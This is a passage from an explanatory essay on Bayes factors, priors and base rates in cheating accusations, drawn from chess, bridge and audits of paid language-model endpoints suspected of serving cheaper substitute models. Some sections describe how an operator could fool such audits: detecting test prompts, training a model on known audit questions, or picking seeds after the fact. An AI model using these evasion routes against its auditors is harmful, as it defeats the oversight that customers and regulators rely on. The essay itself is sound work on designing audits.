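A Bayes factor for the whole record accounts for the search without any special correction. Suppose the accuser alleges that Nakamura cheated in one of the 76 runs, without knowing which, and that cheating guarantees a streak. Each run has a 1/76 chance of being the one in which he cheated. If exactly one run contains a streak, the Bayes factor is 35/76, or 0.46, which slightly favours honesty. An honest player would average about 2.2 such streaks and a player who cheated in one run about 3.1, so a single streak is closer to what honesty predicts. With Rosenthal's probability of 1 in 231, the Bayes factor would be about 3, which is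 weak evidence of cheating. The Bayes factor would be the full 35 only if the accuser had a reason to suspect that particular run before seeing the results, such as a tip-off about that evening.

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether Bayesian calculations need adjusting for selection. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes Philip Dawid's 1994 argument that they do not, because posterior distributions are "already fully conditioned on the data". That argument holds for someone who has all the data, but the paper describes a case in which it fails. If every experiment has the same chance of success and a reader learns only of those with at least two successes, the reader has to allow for that filter. An adjudicator who sees only the worst-looking stretch of an agent's log is in a similar position, since the same policy normally produced the rest of the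 log.

*Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) corrects for selection with a "selective likelihood", the probability of the data given that they passed the selection. In the chess example, an adjudicator who knows only that there is a streak somewhere in the 76 runs should compare the probability of such a streak under honest play, 89%, with its probability under cheating, which is at most 100%. The Bayes factor is at most 1.12, so the streak's existence is almost no evidence of cheating.

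Nakamura's real opponents varied widely in strength, so Rosenthal used the actual ratings to simulate all 57,421 of Nakamura's games 10,000 times. The least probable streak in the real record, from March 2020, had a probability of 1 in 6,943, and 45% of the simulations contained a streak at least that improbable. The streak that Kramnik questioned ranked eleventh. Rosenthal also checked the 21 least probable streaks together and found nothing unusual. When he limited the analysis to three-minute games, as Kramnik had demanded, the record looked even more ordinary.

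Rosenthal points out that none of this rules out cheating. Someone who cheated in every game would gain a very high rating, which would make the streaks look normal. Someone who cheated in every second game would have few long streaks. An auditor who estimates an agent's claimed policy from its earlier logs faces the first problem, because the estimate will include any deviation that was there from the start. The auditor can avoid this problem if the operator has stated the policy in numbers.

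### Counting from a fixed start

Maharaj and colleagues are right that an accuser may stop collecting data at any time, for any reason, but the accuser has to fix the starting point in advance and keep all the data from that point on.

Suppose an accuser names the 40% policy and then, starting with the purchasing agent's next purchase, updates a Bayes factor that begins at 1. Each affiliated purchase multiplies it by 2.67 and each independent one by 0.71. If the agent follows its 15% policy, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71 = 1. The Bayes factor therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game. Even if the gambler plans to quit on reaching k dollars, the average final amount cannot exceed one dollar, so the chance of reaching k is at most 1/k.

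By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that the running Bayes factor ever reaches k under the claimed policy is at most 1/k, however long the accuser watches. With a threshold of 100, at most 1% of honest agents will ever trigger an accusation. A p-value recalculated after each purchase has no such limit, because an honest agent's p-value will almost certainly fall below 0.01 at some point if the accuser watches long enough. A running Bayes factor is an example of an *e-value*, a non-negative quantity whose average under the claimed policy is at most 1. An average of e-values is also an e-value, so an accuser who isn't sure which alternative policy to name, or when a deviation began, can list several possibilities in advance and average their running Bayes factors. Auditors of paid model endpoints can apply the same bound to a stream of queries.

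If the starting point is fixed in advance, an honest agent's chance of ever reaching a Bayes factor of 135 is at most 0.74%. This bound fails if the accuser picks the starting point after reading the log. Five affiliated purchases in a row carry a Bayes factor of 135, and an honest agent that makes 20,000 purchases has about a 72% chance of producing such a run somewhere. The accuser can then reach 135 by starting the count at the run's first purchase.

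Reading 1/k as the probability that the agent is honest is the prosecutor's fallacy again, because the bound takes no account of the prior. If 1 operator in 1,000 runs the 40% policy, an agent whose running Bayes factor has just reached 100 still has about a 91% chance of being honest, even though at most 1% of honest agents ever reach 100.

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, built a sequential test of this kind for chess. The test ignores winning streaks and checks whether a player's accuracy rises just after positions become difficult, as it might if the player consulted a computer at those moments. It compares each game with the player's earlier honest games to get a p-value, then converts the p-value into a multiplier. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the running total by 4.45, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.64. The test flags the player if the total reaches 100. Ville's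 bound applies to the total, but the total isn't a Bayes factor against a named alternative, so an adjudicator can't simply multiply it by prior odds.

In 400 simulated runs of 46 games by an honest player with Nakamura's level of accuracy, the test raised no flags. This puts the false-alarm rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence, in line with the 1% limit that the theory guarantees. Because the simulated player was honest by construction, the result is not evidence about whether the real Nakamura cheated. A clean result for a real player would also be weak evidence of honesty. Over 60 simulated games, the test flagged 98% of players with blatant computer help, but only 46% with moderate help and 2.5% with mild help. If it never flags an honest player, the absence of a flag barely lowers the odds of mild cheating, multiplying them by 0.975.

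### A code in the angle of a card

The Bayes factor for Nakamura's streak was modest, so the conclusion depended on the prior. In the Fantoni and Nunes bridge case, the Bayes factor was enormous, and the dispute was mostly about where the alternative hypothesis had come from.

In bridge, two partners who cannot see each other's cards play against another pair. The first card the defenders play is the opening lead. Partners may agree on what the choice of card means, provided their opponents can find out, but they may not signal by how they lay it on the table. Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes played for Monaco at the 2014 European championships. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018), the Dutch amateur Maaijke Mevius studied videos of six of their thirteen matches. She came to suspect that they placed the lead vertically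 if they held an ace, king or queen in that suit, and horizontally otherwise. The professional player Kit Woolsey tested a slightly extended version of this rule on ten matches, and it predicted 82 of 85 leads.

Boonstra and Meester (2025), in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes*, compared two explanations. The first is that the pair used the code and followed it 90% of the time, which allows for slips. The probability of 82 matches and 3 mismatches, in the order they occurred, is 0.9⁸² × 0.1³, or about 1 in 6 million. The second explanation is that orientation had nothing to do with the cards held. Boonstra and Meester did not know how often the players would then lay a card horizontally, so they averaged over every rate from 0% to 100%. The probability of the observed 45 horizontal and 40 vertical leads, again in their exact order, is about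 1 in 2.5 × 10²⁶. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 4 × 10¹⁹. (Their paper prints 83 matches, but this Bayes factor follows from 82, the number in the court's award.)

### What prior a code found in the data deserves

The players' experts stressed that Mevius had found the code by watching the pair play. One of them, Miguel Angel Canela, called this "fishing for a hypothesis". To show that anyone who searches long enough will find a rule that fits, he produced a rival code in which a vertical card meant an ace and a 4 in the suit, or a king, or five cards without a jack, or a singleton (the only card held in a suit) led by Nunes.

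Boonstra and Meester agree that some code will fit almost any sequence of cards, and they deal with this through the prior. If ψ is the prior probability that the pair cheated by orienting their leads, and a cheating pair could have chosen any of M usable codes, then a typical code has a prior of ψ/M. The posterior odds of this code against random placement are

(4 × 10¹⁹ / M) × ψ / (1 − ψ).

M is limited because a code has to give the partner a real advantage and the players have to be able to apply it at the table. A code that reveals who holds the two of clubs gives no real advantage, and players couldn't apply one whose meaning changes with the number of the deal and depends on queens in other suits. Mevius's code, which is simple and tells the partner something useful, should get at least an average share of the prior, and Canela's should get much less.

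Greg Lawler, a mathematician who advised the European Bridge League, allowed for a million possible codes. With that value of M and a prior of 1 in 1,000 that the pair cheated this way, the odds are still about 40 billion to 1 that they used the code.

The same formula gives low odds to a code invented purely to fit the data. Suppose someone copied the orientation of each of the 85 leads from the videos and called that list the code. It would match all 85, so its Bayes factor would be about 3 × 10²², far higher than that of Mevius's code. But there are 2⁸⁵ such lists, or about 4 × 10²⁵, and before the play nobody had a reason to prefer one over another. The posterior odds that the pair used that particular list are therefore less than a thousandth of the prior odds that they cheated.

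Testing the code on fresh data is the more familiar remedy. The seven matches that Mevius had not studied contained 59 usable leads, and all of them fitted the code. The 27 leads with a high card were vertical, and the 32 without one were horizontal. In Boonstra and Meester's model, these 59 leads alone give a Bayes factor of about 6 × 10¹⁵. An adjudicator who started from the same prior of 1 in 1,000, divided it among a million codes and ignored the first six matches would still reach odds of about 6 million to 1. The fresh data had two problems. The league dropped the part of the rule about singletons, and the people who classified the cards knew the code. Neither problem could plausibly account for so large a number.

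A reviewer of agent logs can also easily find a suspicious pattern by trying many rules. Suppose a reviewer tries 1,000 rules on the purchasing agent, such as "prefers the affiliated supplier for large orders on Fridays", and reports the one with the highest Bayes factor, which is 148. If 1 operator in 5 deviates and each rule is an equally likely form of deviation, the odds for that rule are (1/4) × (148/1,000), a probability of less than 4%. If the reviewer had named the rule in advance as the only likely deviation, the probability would have been 97%. Nobody can say exactly how many rules a reviewer has implicitly tried, so it is better to fix the rule and then test it on logs the reviewer has not opened. Older logs are safer for this than new ones, because an operator who hears of the accusation can change the agent.

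### How the tribunals ruled

In 2016 the Italian bridge federation banned Fantoni and Nunes for three years each, and its appeal court upheld the bans, according to the Neapolitan Club's *Fantoni-Nunes*. The English Bridge Union's *Fantoni-Nunes banned by EBL* reports that the European Bridge League then banned each player for five years and banned them from playing together for life. The League's disciplinary committee had accepted the players' objection about fishing and relied only on the matches that Mevius had not used.

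The players then appealed the European ban to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Their expert, Marjolaine Viret, accused the league's experts of the prosecutor's fallacy. Lawler, for instance, had calculated only how improbable the card placements would be if they were random, but declared that there was signalling "beyond any reasonable doubt". Viret was right about the logic, and right that this judgment belonged to the arbitrators. With odds in the billions, though, the mistake would hardly have affected the result.

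In January 2018 the court overturned the ban by a majority. Its standard of proof was "comfortable satisfaction", which lies between a balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt and becomes stricter as the charge becomes more serious. The majority found the alleged code inconsistent. At least 15 cards lay at an angle between 20 and 70 degrees, so a partner might have misread them, and 8 of 112 leads did not match the code. The players' bridge expert had found many deals in which the code would have been useless and a few in which the players had acted against it. Even the league's experts said they might have identified only part of the code.

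Most of these objections weaken the claim that the pair used exactly this code, but they do little to support the idea that the pair placed their cards at random. Boonstra and Meester's model already allows for mismatches in 10% of leads. Even if Mevius found only part of a larger code, that part would still explain the cards far better than chance.

The majority also objected that the league's calculations left out diagonal cards, and thought that leaving them out would raise the rate of matches. But excluding cards for their angle, regardless of the hand they came from, does not create a link between angle and high cards. When the league's expert kept only the 69 leads within 10 degrees of horizontal or vertical, the probability of a match that close by chance was still about 1 in 19 quadrillion.

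The rule itself gave the majority a better reason for caution, because it forbids exchanging information by a *prearranged* method. The figure of 4 × 10¹⁹ compares the code only with random placement. If both players unconsciously turned a card when they held an honour in the suit, that habit would predict the same cards as the code, and the Bayes factor between the two would be about 1. The adjudicator would then have to decide how plausible it is that two partners share such a habit. It may be very implausible, but nobody could put the odds against it at 10¹⁹ to 1. The league argued that the players had offered no innocent explanation, but the majority dismissed this because it did not accept that the league had proved the placement non-random.

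The court said that its decision "does not mean that the Players are innocent of any wrongdoing". The league did not appeal further. According to a message that the Neapolitan Club published, the league's Swiss lawyer advised that the grounds for appeal were extremely limited and that even a successful appeal would return the case to the same panel. In February 2018 the league was still excluding both players from its events, according to *EBL blijft Fantoni en Nunes weren* (2018) in the Dutch bridge magazine IMP.

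## Paid model endpoints accused of serving another model

An auditor who suspects a paid model endpoint can often get something close to an honest rerun for comparison, which nobody could get from Fantoni and Nunes. An *endpoint* is an internet address where a customer's software sends prompts and receives a language model's answers for a fee. The model the operator names is the claimed policy, since a model is a rule that gives every possible answer a probability. The suspected deviation is that a cheaper model writes some or all of the answers. The cheaper model may be older, smaller, or a *quantized* copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save on hardware.

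Customers see only the text that comes back, so most audits are "black-box": they compare the endpoint's answers with answers from a copy of the model that the auditor trusts. (Replaying an answer token by token is stricter, but usually requires the operator to share its random seeds.)

### How the tests work

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for endpoints that claim to serve a model anyone can download. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint and collects one answer to each, then has a trusted copy of the claimed model answer every prompt 100 times. To score an answer, the trusted copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable at each step. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so an answer full of words the claimed model would rarely choose scores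 high.

The auditor then ranks the endpoint's answer among the 100 trusted answers to the same prompt. If the endpoint runs the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest, so the ranks from 100 prompts should be spread evenly. The auditor checks this with a standard test of evenness and flags the endpoint if the p-value is below 0.05.

Zhu and colleagues simulated operators who secretly send a share of requests to a substitute, and averaged the detection rate over all shares from 0% to 100%. The average was 39% to 64% for copies quantized to 4 bits per number, and 86% to 90% for hidden instructions that disable a model's safety training. For 8-bit copies of two of the three models, it was 4.9%, about the same as the test's intended false-alarm rate.

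A test published in October 2026 is aimed at operators who substitute only a small share of the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the regularity that Mudireddy and colleagues proved: the average negative log-probability of a model's own text stays close to its average entropy. For each answer the auditor computes

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ is the negative log-probability of token t under the claimed model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance that this quantity would have if the claimed model had drawn the token. An answer from the claimed model usually has a z near 0, while one from another model tends to contain tokens that push z up.

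Operators also choose a *temperature*, which sets how random the model's choices are, and an unexpected temperature shifts z for every answer. The auditor therefore uses the temperature at which the z-scores of all 200 answers centre on zero. This removes a shift common to all the answers, but if a substitute wrote twenty of them, some will still look odd at any temperature. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold, which is between 5 and 8 depending on the model and the length of the answers.

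### Honest endpoints that look dishonest

Two operators can honestly serve the same model and still produce different text. Many add a *system prompt*, instructions that the model reads before the customer's own. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared each of five small models with itself, changing only the system prompt. Of the 15 comparisons, the test by Zhu and colleagues flagged 8. An older test from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which compares answers character by character, flagged 10. It flagged three of the five models even when the system prompt was a single space. *AgentProv* also scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format.

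A sensitive enough test of whether two endpoints behave identically will flag almost every provider, because even trivial differences can trigger it. Zhu and colleagues found that the character-by-character test flagged one company's Mistral endpoint every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, and 21% of the time once they put the space back. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared companies that offered the same downloadable model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, which they attribute to quantization and differences in low-level software.

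An auditor should therefore count a set of distributions as honest, and flag an endpoint only if it fits none of them. Gao and colleagues allowed two, the model at full precision and at half precision. Mei and colleagues allowed 16 to 19, with various temperatures, precisions, system prompts and penalties on repeated words. For each configuration, they simulated honest audits and found the count of odd answers that 95% of those audits did not exceed. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold. If they had left out the repetition penalties, the test would have flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits instead of 3.5%.

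Counting more configurations as honest makes cheating harder to detect. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated the two older tests to allow for the same configurations, neither could detect an operator who substituted 10% of short answers. Which configurations should count as honest depends on what the operator promised, and statistics cannot settle it. For example, an operator who promises only a model's name, as many do, leaves it unclear whether a 4-bit copy still counts as that model. Of the nine companies that Gao and colleagues audited, only two disclosed optimisations that could change the answers.

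### From a flag to a Bayes factor

The Bayes factor of a flag is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. If a test detects 90% of deviating endpoints and flags 10% of honest ones, a flag has a Bayes factor of 9. If 35% of comparable endpoints deviate, the prior odds are 35 to 65, and the posterior probability that a flagged endpoint deviates is about 83%. If only 2% deviate, that probability is about 16%. A clean result has a Bayes factor of 10% / 90%, or 1/9.

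The table applies this ratio to the results of Mei and colleagues, with 200 requests per audit. The substitute model produces 10% of the answers. It is the previous release for the Qwen model and a closely related model for Gemma. The false-alarm rate is that of the worst-scoring honest endpoint.

| Claimed model and longest answer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Bayes factor of a flag | Bayes factor of a clean result |
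|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, 30 tokens | 33% | 3.5% | 9 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 400 tokens | 69% | 0.2% | 345 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-4-31B, 30 tokens | 89% | 0.3% | 297 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B, 400 tokens | 100% | 6.9% | 14 | near 0 |

The Bayes factor of 345 depends heavily on which endpoints count as honest. Mei and colleagues measured false alarms on 26 endpoints that add no documented system prompt, 17 of them serving Qwen. They excluded one Qwen endpoint whose operator openly adds its own system prompt. The test flagged that endpoint in 99% of audits with long answers, but the operator is doing what its documentation describes, so it isn't deviating. Including the endpoint raises the average false-alarm rate among the Qwen endpoints to about 5.5% and lowers the Bayes factor to about 12.

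The detection rate depends on which alternative policy is suspected. When the same previous release of Qwen came from the developer's own platform, the test almost never detected the 10% substitution in long answers, so a flag would be hardly any evidence for that accusation. A flag from the rank-based test is also hardly any evidence that the substitute is an 8-bit copy of Gemma, because the 4.9% detection rate divided by the 5% false positive rate is about 1.

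Repeating the audit may not help. Two flags with a Bayes factor of 9 each would give a combined factor of 81 if they were independent, but a system prompt that triggered the first flag will probably trigger the second. The auditor has to look for the shared cause, as with the corrupted price feed. Ville's bound on a running Bayes factor doesn't protect an honest operator who uses such a prompt either, since it assumes that the auditor has described honest behaviour correctly.

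### When the auditor publishes only a p-value

Some audits report a p-value but no detection rate for the case at hand. For example, the method in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly prompts an endpoint to pick a letter, number or colour, compares its preferences with those of the official service, and combines the results into one p-value. An adjudicator can't convert this p-value into a Bayes factor without specifying an alternative policy, but can often calculate an upper bound on the Bayes factor.

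The statisticians Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger published the usual ceiling in 2001. For a p-value below 1/e, or about 0.37,

Bayes factor ≤ 1 / (−e × p × ln p),

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For larger p-values the ceiling is 1.

| p-value | Highest Bayes factor | Highest posterior, prior 2% | Highest posterior, prior 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 5% | 57% |
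| 0.01 | 8 | 14% | 81% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 52% | 97% |

A p-value of exactly 0.05 is therefore weak evidence. A flag for "p below 0.05" can have a much higher Bayes factor because it also covers results far below 0.05. At a detection rate of 90%, its Bayes factor is 18.

*From p-Values to Posterior Probabilities of Hypothesis* (2022) describes the family of alternatives behind the formula. Under the claimed policy, all p-values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, so their density is 1. Suppose that under deviation their density is ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and a lower ξ makes small p-values more common. The Bayes factor for deviation is the second density divided by the first, which is ξp^(ξ−1). For the observed p, it is highest at ξ = −1/ln p, and substituting that value gives the ceiling.

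The ceiling also holds for a wider class of alternatives that meet a condition which *Blending Bayesian and frequentist methods according to the precision of prior information* (2011) describes in terms of the hazard rate. Among audits of a deviating endpoint with a p-value below a given level, the share with a p-value below a tenth of that level must not decrease as the level gets lower.

A sharply defined alternative can break this condition, as it does for the purchasing agent. Its p-value of 0.0013 would put the ceiling at about 43, yet the Bayes factor for the 40% policy was 148. Under that policy, 87% of logs have a p-value below 0.1, 67% of those fall below 0.01, and 42% of the logs below 0.01 also fall below 0.001. The share decreases, so the ceiling does not apply. The ceiling suits an accuser who has only a vague alternative, but one who can name the policy should calculate the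 Bayes factor directly.

The ceiling has two other weaknesses. *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) points out that it doesn't depend on sample size, whereas a real Bayes factor does. After 100,000 requests, a p-value of 0.01 may be much weaker evidence than the ceiling of 8 suggests, since most substitutes would have produced a far smaller p-value. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) notes that such bounds never go below 1, so the ceiling can never count in the operator's favour.

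### Estimating how many endpoints deviate

The 35% prior used above is close to the flag rate in a real audit. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints from nine companies, all claiming to serve one of four Meta Llama models, and flagged 11. The services have changed since then, so the results are out of date, but they show how to get from a flag rate to a base rate.

If a share π of endpoints deviate, the flags consist of the deviating endpoints that the test detects and the honest ones that it flags by mistake:

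flag rate = π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate.

Solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Zhang, Zhang and Qin use the same formula within a single endpoint, to estimate what share of its requests go to a substitute.

Gao and colleagues designed their test to have a false-alarm rate of 1%, and in simulations its median detection rate for quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%. This gives a corrected share of (0.355 − 0.01) / (0.774 − 0.01), or 45%. The simulations used an easier version of the test, so the real detection rate was probably lower, which would raise the estimate. But the false-alarm rate of 1% holds only if every honest endpoint matches one of the two allowed precisions. If system prompts and missing spaces raised it to 20%, the corrected share would be 27%, and at 30% it would be 12%. At 35.5% or more,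 false alarms alone could account for all the flags.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined *shadow APIs*. These resellers offer access to proprietary models in places where the developers do not sell it, and they do not document where their answers come from. The study identified 17 of them, which 187 research papers had used, and audited eight models at each of three. It used LLMmap, a program that sends an endpoint a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the best match was a model other than the one on sale. Two of the three resellers, for example, sold a "GPT-5" that most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small downloadable model.

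They also measured the program's error rates on six endpoints they had set up themselves, and found 3% for false alarms and 95% for detection. Correcting for these errors barely changes the estimate, from 45.8% to (0.458 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03) = 47%. But when they ran the character-by-character test on the same 24 endpoints, it flagged 11 with competition mathematics questions and 16 with science questions. Correcting these counts with the test's measured rates of 4.67% for false alarms and 81.33% for detection gives 54% and 81%. Since the endpoints were the same, error rates measured on a few test cases evidently don't apply to every set of prompts.

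The 47% is also a rate of deviation, and is little evidence of how much of that deviation was deliberate. At four of the 11 endpoints, the matched model was larger or newer than the one on sale, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. Saving money doesn't obviously explain those mismatches, but a carelessly configured routing table or a matching error might. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call such mismatches "deceptive model claims" but state that the term does not establish the operator's intent.

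### How an operator's record changes the prior

A base rate for the whole market leaves out what auditors already know about the accused operator. Gao and colleagues' results included 11 flags, seven of them for Perplexity and Amazon Bedrock, while four of the nine companies had none. A *Beta distribution* can combine the group's rate with an operator's own record. Beta(a, b) describes uncertainty about an operator's deviation rate, with an average of a / (a + b). After auditors find k deviations in n periods, it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

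Suppose operators of purchasing agents deviate in 10% of periods on average, and their deviation rates follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution. If an operator has no deviations in 40 audited periods, the distribution for its rate becomes Beta(1, 49), and the probability that it deviates in the next period is 1/50, or 2%. If it has five deviations in 40 periods, the distribution becomes Beta(6, 44), and the probability is 12%. If each operator's next log then shows nine affiliated purchases out of twenty, the Bayes factor of 148 raises the probability that it deviated in that period to 75% for the first operator and 95% for the second.

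How much the record matters depends on how much operators differ. All three rows below start from an average of 10%:

| Shared prior | Prior after 0 in 40 | Posterior | Prior after 5 in 40 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 90): operators much alike | 7% | 92% | 11% | 95% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 2% | 75% | 12% | 95% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9): most never deviate, a few often do | 0.2% | 27% | 12% | 95% |

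Forty clean periods are mostly luck, and do little to predict the next one, if operators deviate at similar rates. But if a few bad operators cause most of the deviations, the same record shows that this operator is probably not one of them. The Llama audits look more like the bottom row. Seven of the companies had four endpoints each, with 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 flags, and the variance of these counts is almost three times what we would expect by chance if all seven had the same rate. A simple fit gives a Beta distribution even more spread out than Beta(0.1, 0.9). However, seven companies is a small sample, and one unusual server setting could explain all of a company's flags.

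The calculation treats the record as a list of known deviations, but auditors usually have a list of flags. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 1 honest operator in 20 will be flagged five or more times in 40 audits. A clean record can also be misleading. If the test detects only 33% of deviations, as in the first row of the table for Qwen and Gemma, 40 audits without a flag lower the prior from 10% to about 4.5%, and the log of nine affiliated purchases then gives 87% instead of 75%.

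Records also go out of date. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited 20 *relays*, resellers that pass requests on to a developer's service. Each relay offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They repeated the audit 11 to 18 days later, comparing each relay with fresh answers from the official service. Seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model they tested twice gained or lost a flag.

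### Choosing the comparison group

The shared prior has to come from some group of operators, and an accused operator belongs to many. Wu and colleagues flagged nine of their 20 relays for at least one model, including seven of the ten that charged less than the official price and two of the other ten. If an adjudicator used those rates as priors (70% and 20%), a flag with a Bayes factor of 9 would give a posterior of 95% for a discounted relay and 69% for one of the others.

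Narrow groups fit the accused more closely, but they are small, so differences between them may be due to chance. A difference as large as seven to two would arise by chance fairly often (p = 0.07), and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that price did not predict how much accuracy customers lost at their 24 endpoints. The adjudicator can again use a Beta distribution as a compromise, giving the overall rate of 45% the weight of ten relays, or Beta(4.5, 5.5), and then adding each price group's results. The prior becomes 57.5% for cheap relays and 32.5% for the others, and the posteriors move closer together, to 92% and 81%. The weight of ten is a judgment, and a larger study could replace it with an estimate.

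A good comparison group is a set of operators with similar incentives and oversight, audited with the same test for the same kind of deviation. None of the published figures is a base rate for model endpoints in general. Gao and colleagues tested established companies serving free models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested three popular resellers with undisclosed sources. Wu and colleagues tested relays that accepted ordinary payment, which they had found through recommendations and web searches. The 10% figure for purchasing agents is invented, and no audit of endpoints could supply the real one.

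The adjudicator should also choose the group before seeing the result, because an accuser can nearly always find a group with a bad record that includes the accused, and the accused can find one with a good record. The base rate must exclude the disputed flag. If the accused is one of the 11 flagged Llama endpoints, the base rate is 10 in 30, counting only the other endpoints.

### Whether other operators' conduct should count

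An honest operator can fairly object to having its case depend on what its competitors do. Suppose an adjudicator upholds accusations at a posterior of 80% or more, and again uses the test with a Bayes factor of 9. A flag is then enough to uphold an accusation in a group where 35% deviate, but not in one where 2% do. The test flags 10% of honest operators in both groups, so the adjudicator will wrongly condemn a tenth of the honest operators in the first group and none in the second. Honest operators in the first group can avoid this risk only by leaving the market.

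Ignoring the group is not neutral, however, because it amounts to assuming a prior of 50%. That is worse for the accused than any base rate discussed so far, except the one for cheap relays and the highest of the corrected flag rates. For most operators in a mostly honest market, the group's record is the best protection against a false alarm.

Whether to use the group's rate as the prior depends on the consequences of the decision. A customer choosing between relays, or an auditor deciding whom to test next, has good reason to use it, because a mistake means only that an honest operator loses one sale or faces one more test. Before imposing a fine or a ban, which would do an honest operator more harm, an adjudicator could cap the prior at, say, 10% for any operator without a bad record of its own. Reaching a posterior of 95% would then take a Bayes factor of at least 171, however dishonest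 the rest of the market is. With this cap, more deviating operators in bad markets would escape punishment, and a regulator that thinks too many are escaping could spend more on each audit to get stronger evidence.

### Spending a good reputation

An operator with a clean record can deviate for a while before the posterior probability of deviation reaches 95%. With the Beta(1, 9) prior, reaching that level requires a Bayes factor of about 139 against the operator with five past deviations and 931 against the one with none. If both switch their purchasing agents to the 40% policy, the evidence will reach the required level after about 27 purchases on average for the operator with past deviations and about 37 for the one without. Forty clean periods therefore allow about ten extra purchases under the 40% policy, a small advantage if the purchases are office supplies but a large one if each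 is a shipload of grain.

One remedy is to count only recent periods. If auditors count only the last ten, a perfect record lowers the prior to 5% instead of 2%, and the posterior after the log with nine affiliated purchases is 89% instead of 75%. This puts operators who have been honest for years at a disadvantage. Alternatively, auditors can test more often when the stakes are high, so that they don't trust an operator with large orders because of its record on small ones.

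An operator can also fake a clean record by recognising audits. Miao and colleagues warn that a relay may send suspected test prompts to the real model and everything else to a substitute, and a long run of clean results would then show only how well the relay spots auditors. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary customer prompts partly for this reason. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one on 48 of their test questions. The small model passed on those questions but failed on 12 new ones, so auditors should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

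An operator can easily shed a bad record by closing down and starting again under another name. For an operator with 20 deviations in 40 periods, this would lower the prior from 42% to the newcomer's 10%. Giving newcomers the deviation rate of other newcomers would remove some of this advantage, but it would also raise the prior for honest newcomers. Tying records to owners would be fairer, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 shadow APIs they studied belonged to individuals with no verifiable identity, and four had already shut down.

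## Token-level replay and the innocent fault

Black-box audits compare an endpoint's answers with all the answers the claimed model might have given, so the operator can still attribute an odd result to chance. An auditor who knows which random numbers the endpoint used can check that explanation. Software generates "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, the *seed*, so the same seed always gives the same sequence.

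Suppose the purchasing agent with the 15% policy draws a number between 0 and 1 before each purchase and picks the affiliated supplier if the number is below 0.15. Its log again has nine affiliated purchases in twenty. If the seed gives draws below 0.15 for exactly those nine, they happened by chance. Suppose instead that five of the nine draws lie between 0.15 and 0.40, and the other fifteen purchases fit both the 15% and the 40% policy. If software errors change 1 purchase in 100 under either policy, each of the five is 99 times as probable under the 40% policy as under the 15% policy. The Bayes factor is then 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, compared with 148 without the seed.

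### How Token-DiFR scores a token

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) turned seeded replay into a test for language models, called Token-DiFR. The test relies on how most serving software picks a token. The model gives every possible next token a number called a *logit*, which is higher for more probable tokens. The software adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. Gumbel noise ensures that each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

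For example, "red" might have a logit of 2.0 and "blue" 1.5. If the seed gives them noise of 0.3 and 1.1, the totals are 2.3 and 2.6, and an honest endpoint writes "blue" even though "red" was more probable. An endpoint that wrote "red" would get a mismatch score of 0.3, the difference between the totals.

The verifier runs a trusted copy of the claimed model over the prompt and the endpoint's answer in a single pass, which is faster than generating the answer again. At each position, it recreates the noise from the seed and scores the endpoint's token by subtracting its total from the highest total. A match scores zero, and a token that the sampling settings should have ruled out gets the maximum score. Because the verifier continues from the endpoint's text, one mismatch does not cause mismatches at later tokens. The verifier averages the scores over hundreds or thousands of tokens and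 flags the endpoint if the average is above a threshold set using honest machines.

The customer should choose the seed, or the operator should commit to it in advance. Otherwise the operator can search for a seed that makes the agent's action consistent with the claimed policy. Under the 15% policy, about one seed in seven would make a single affiliated purchase consistent.

### Why honest machines disagree

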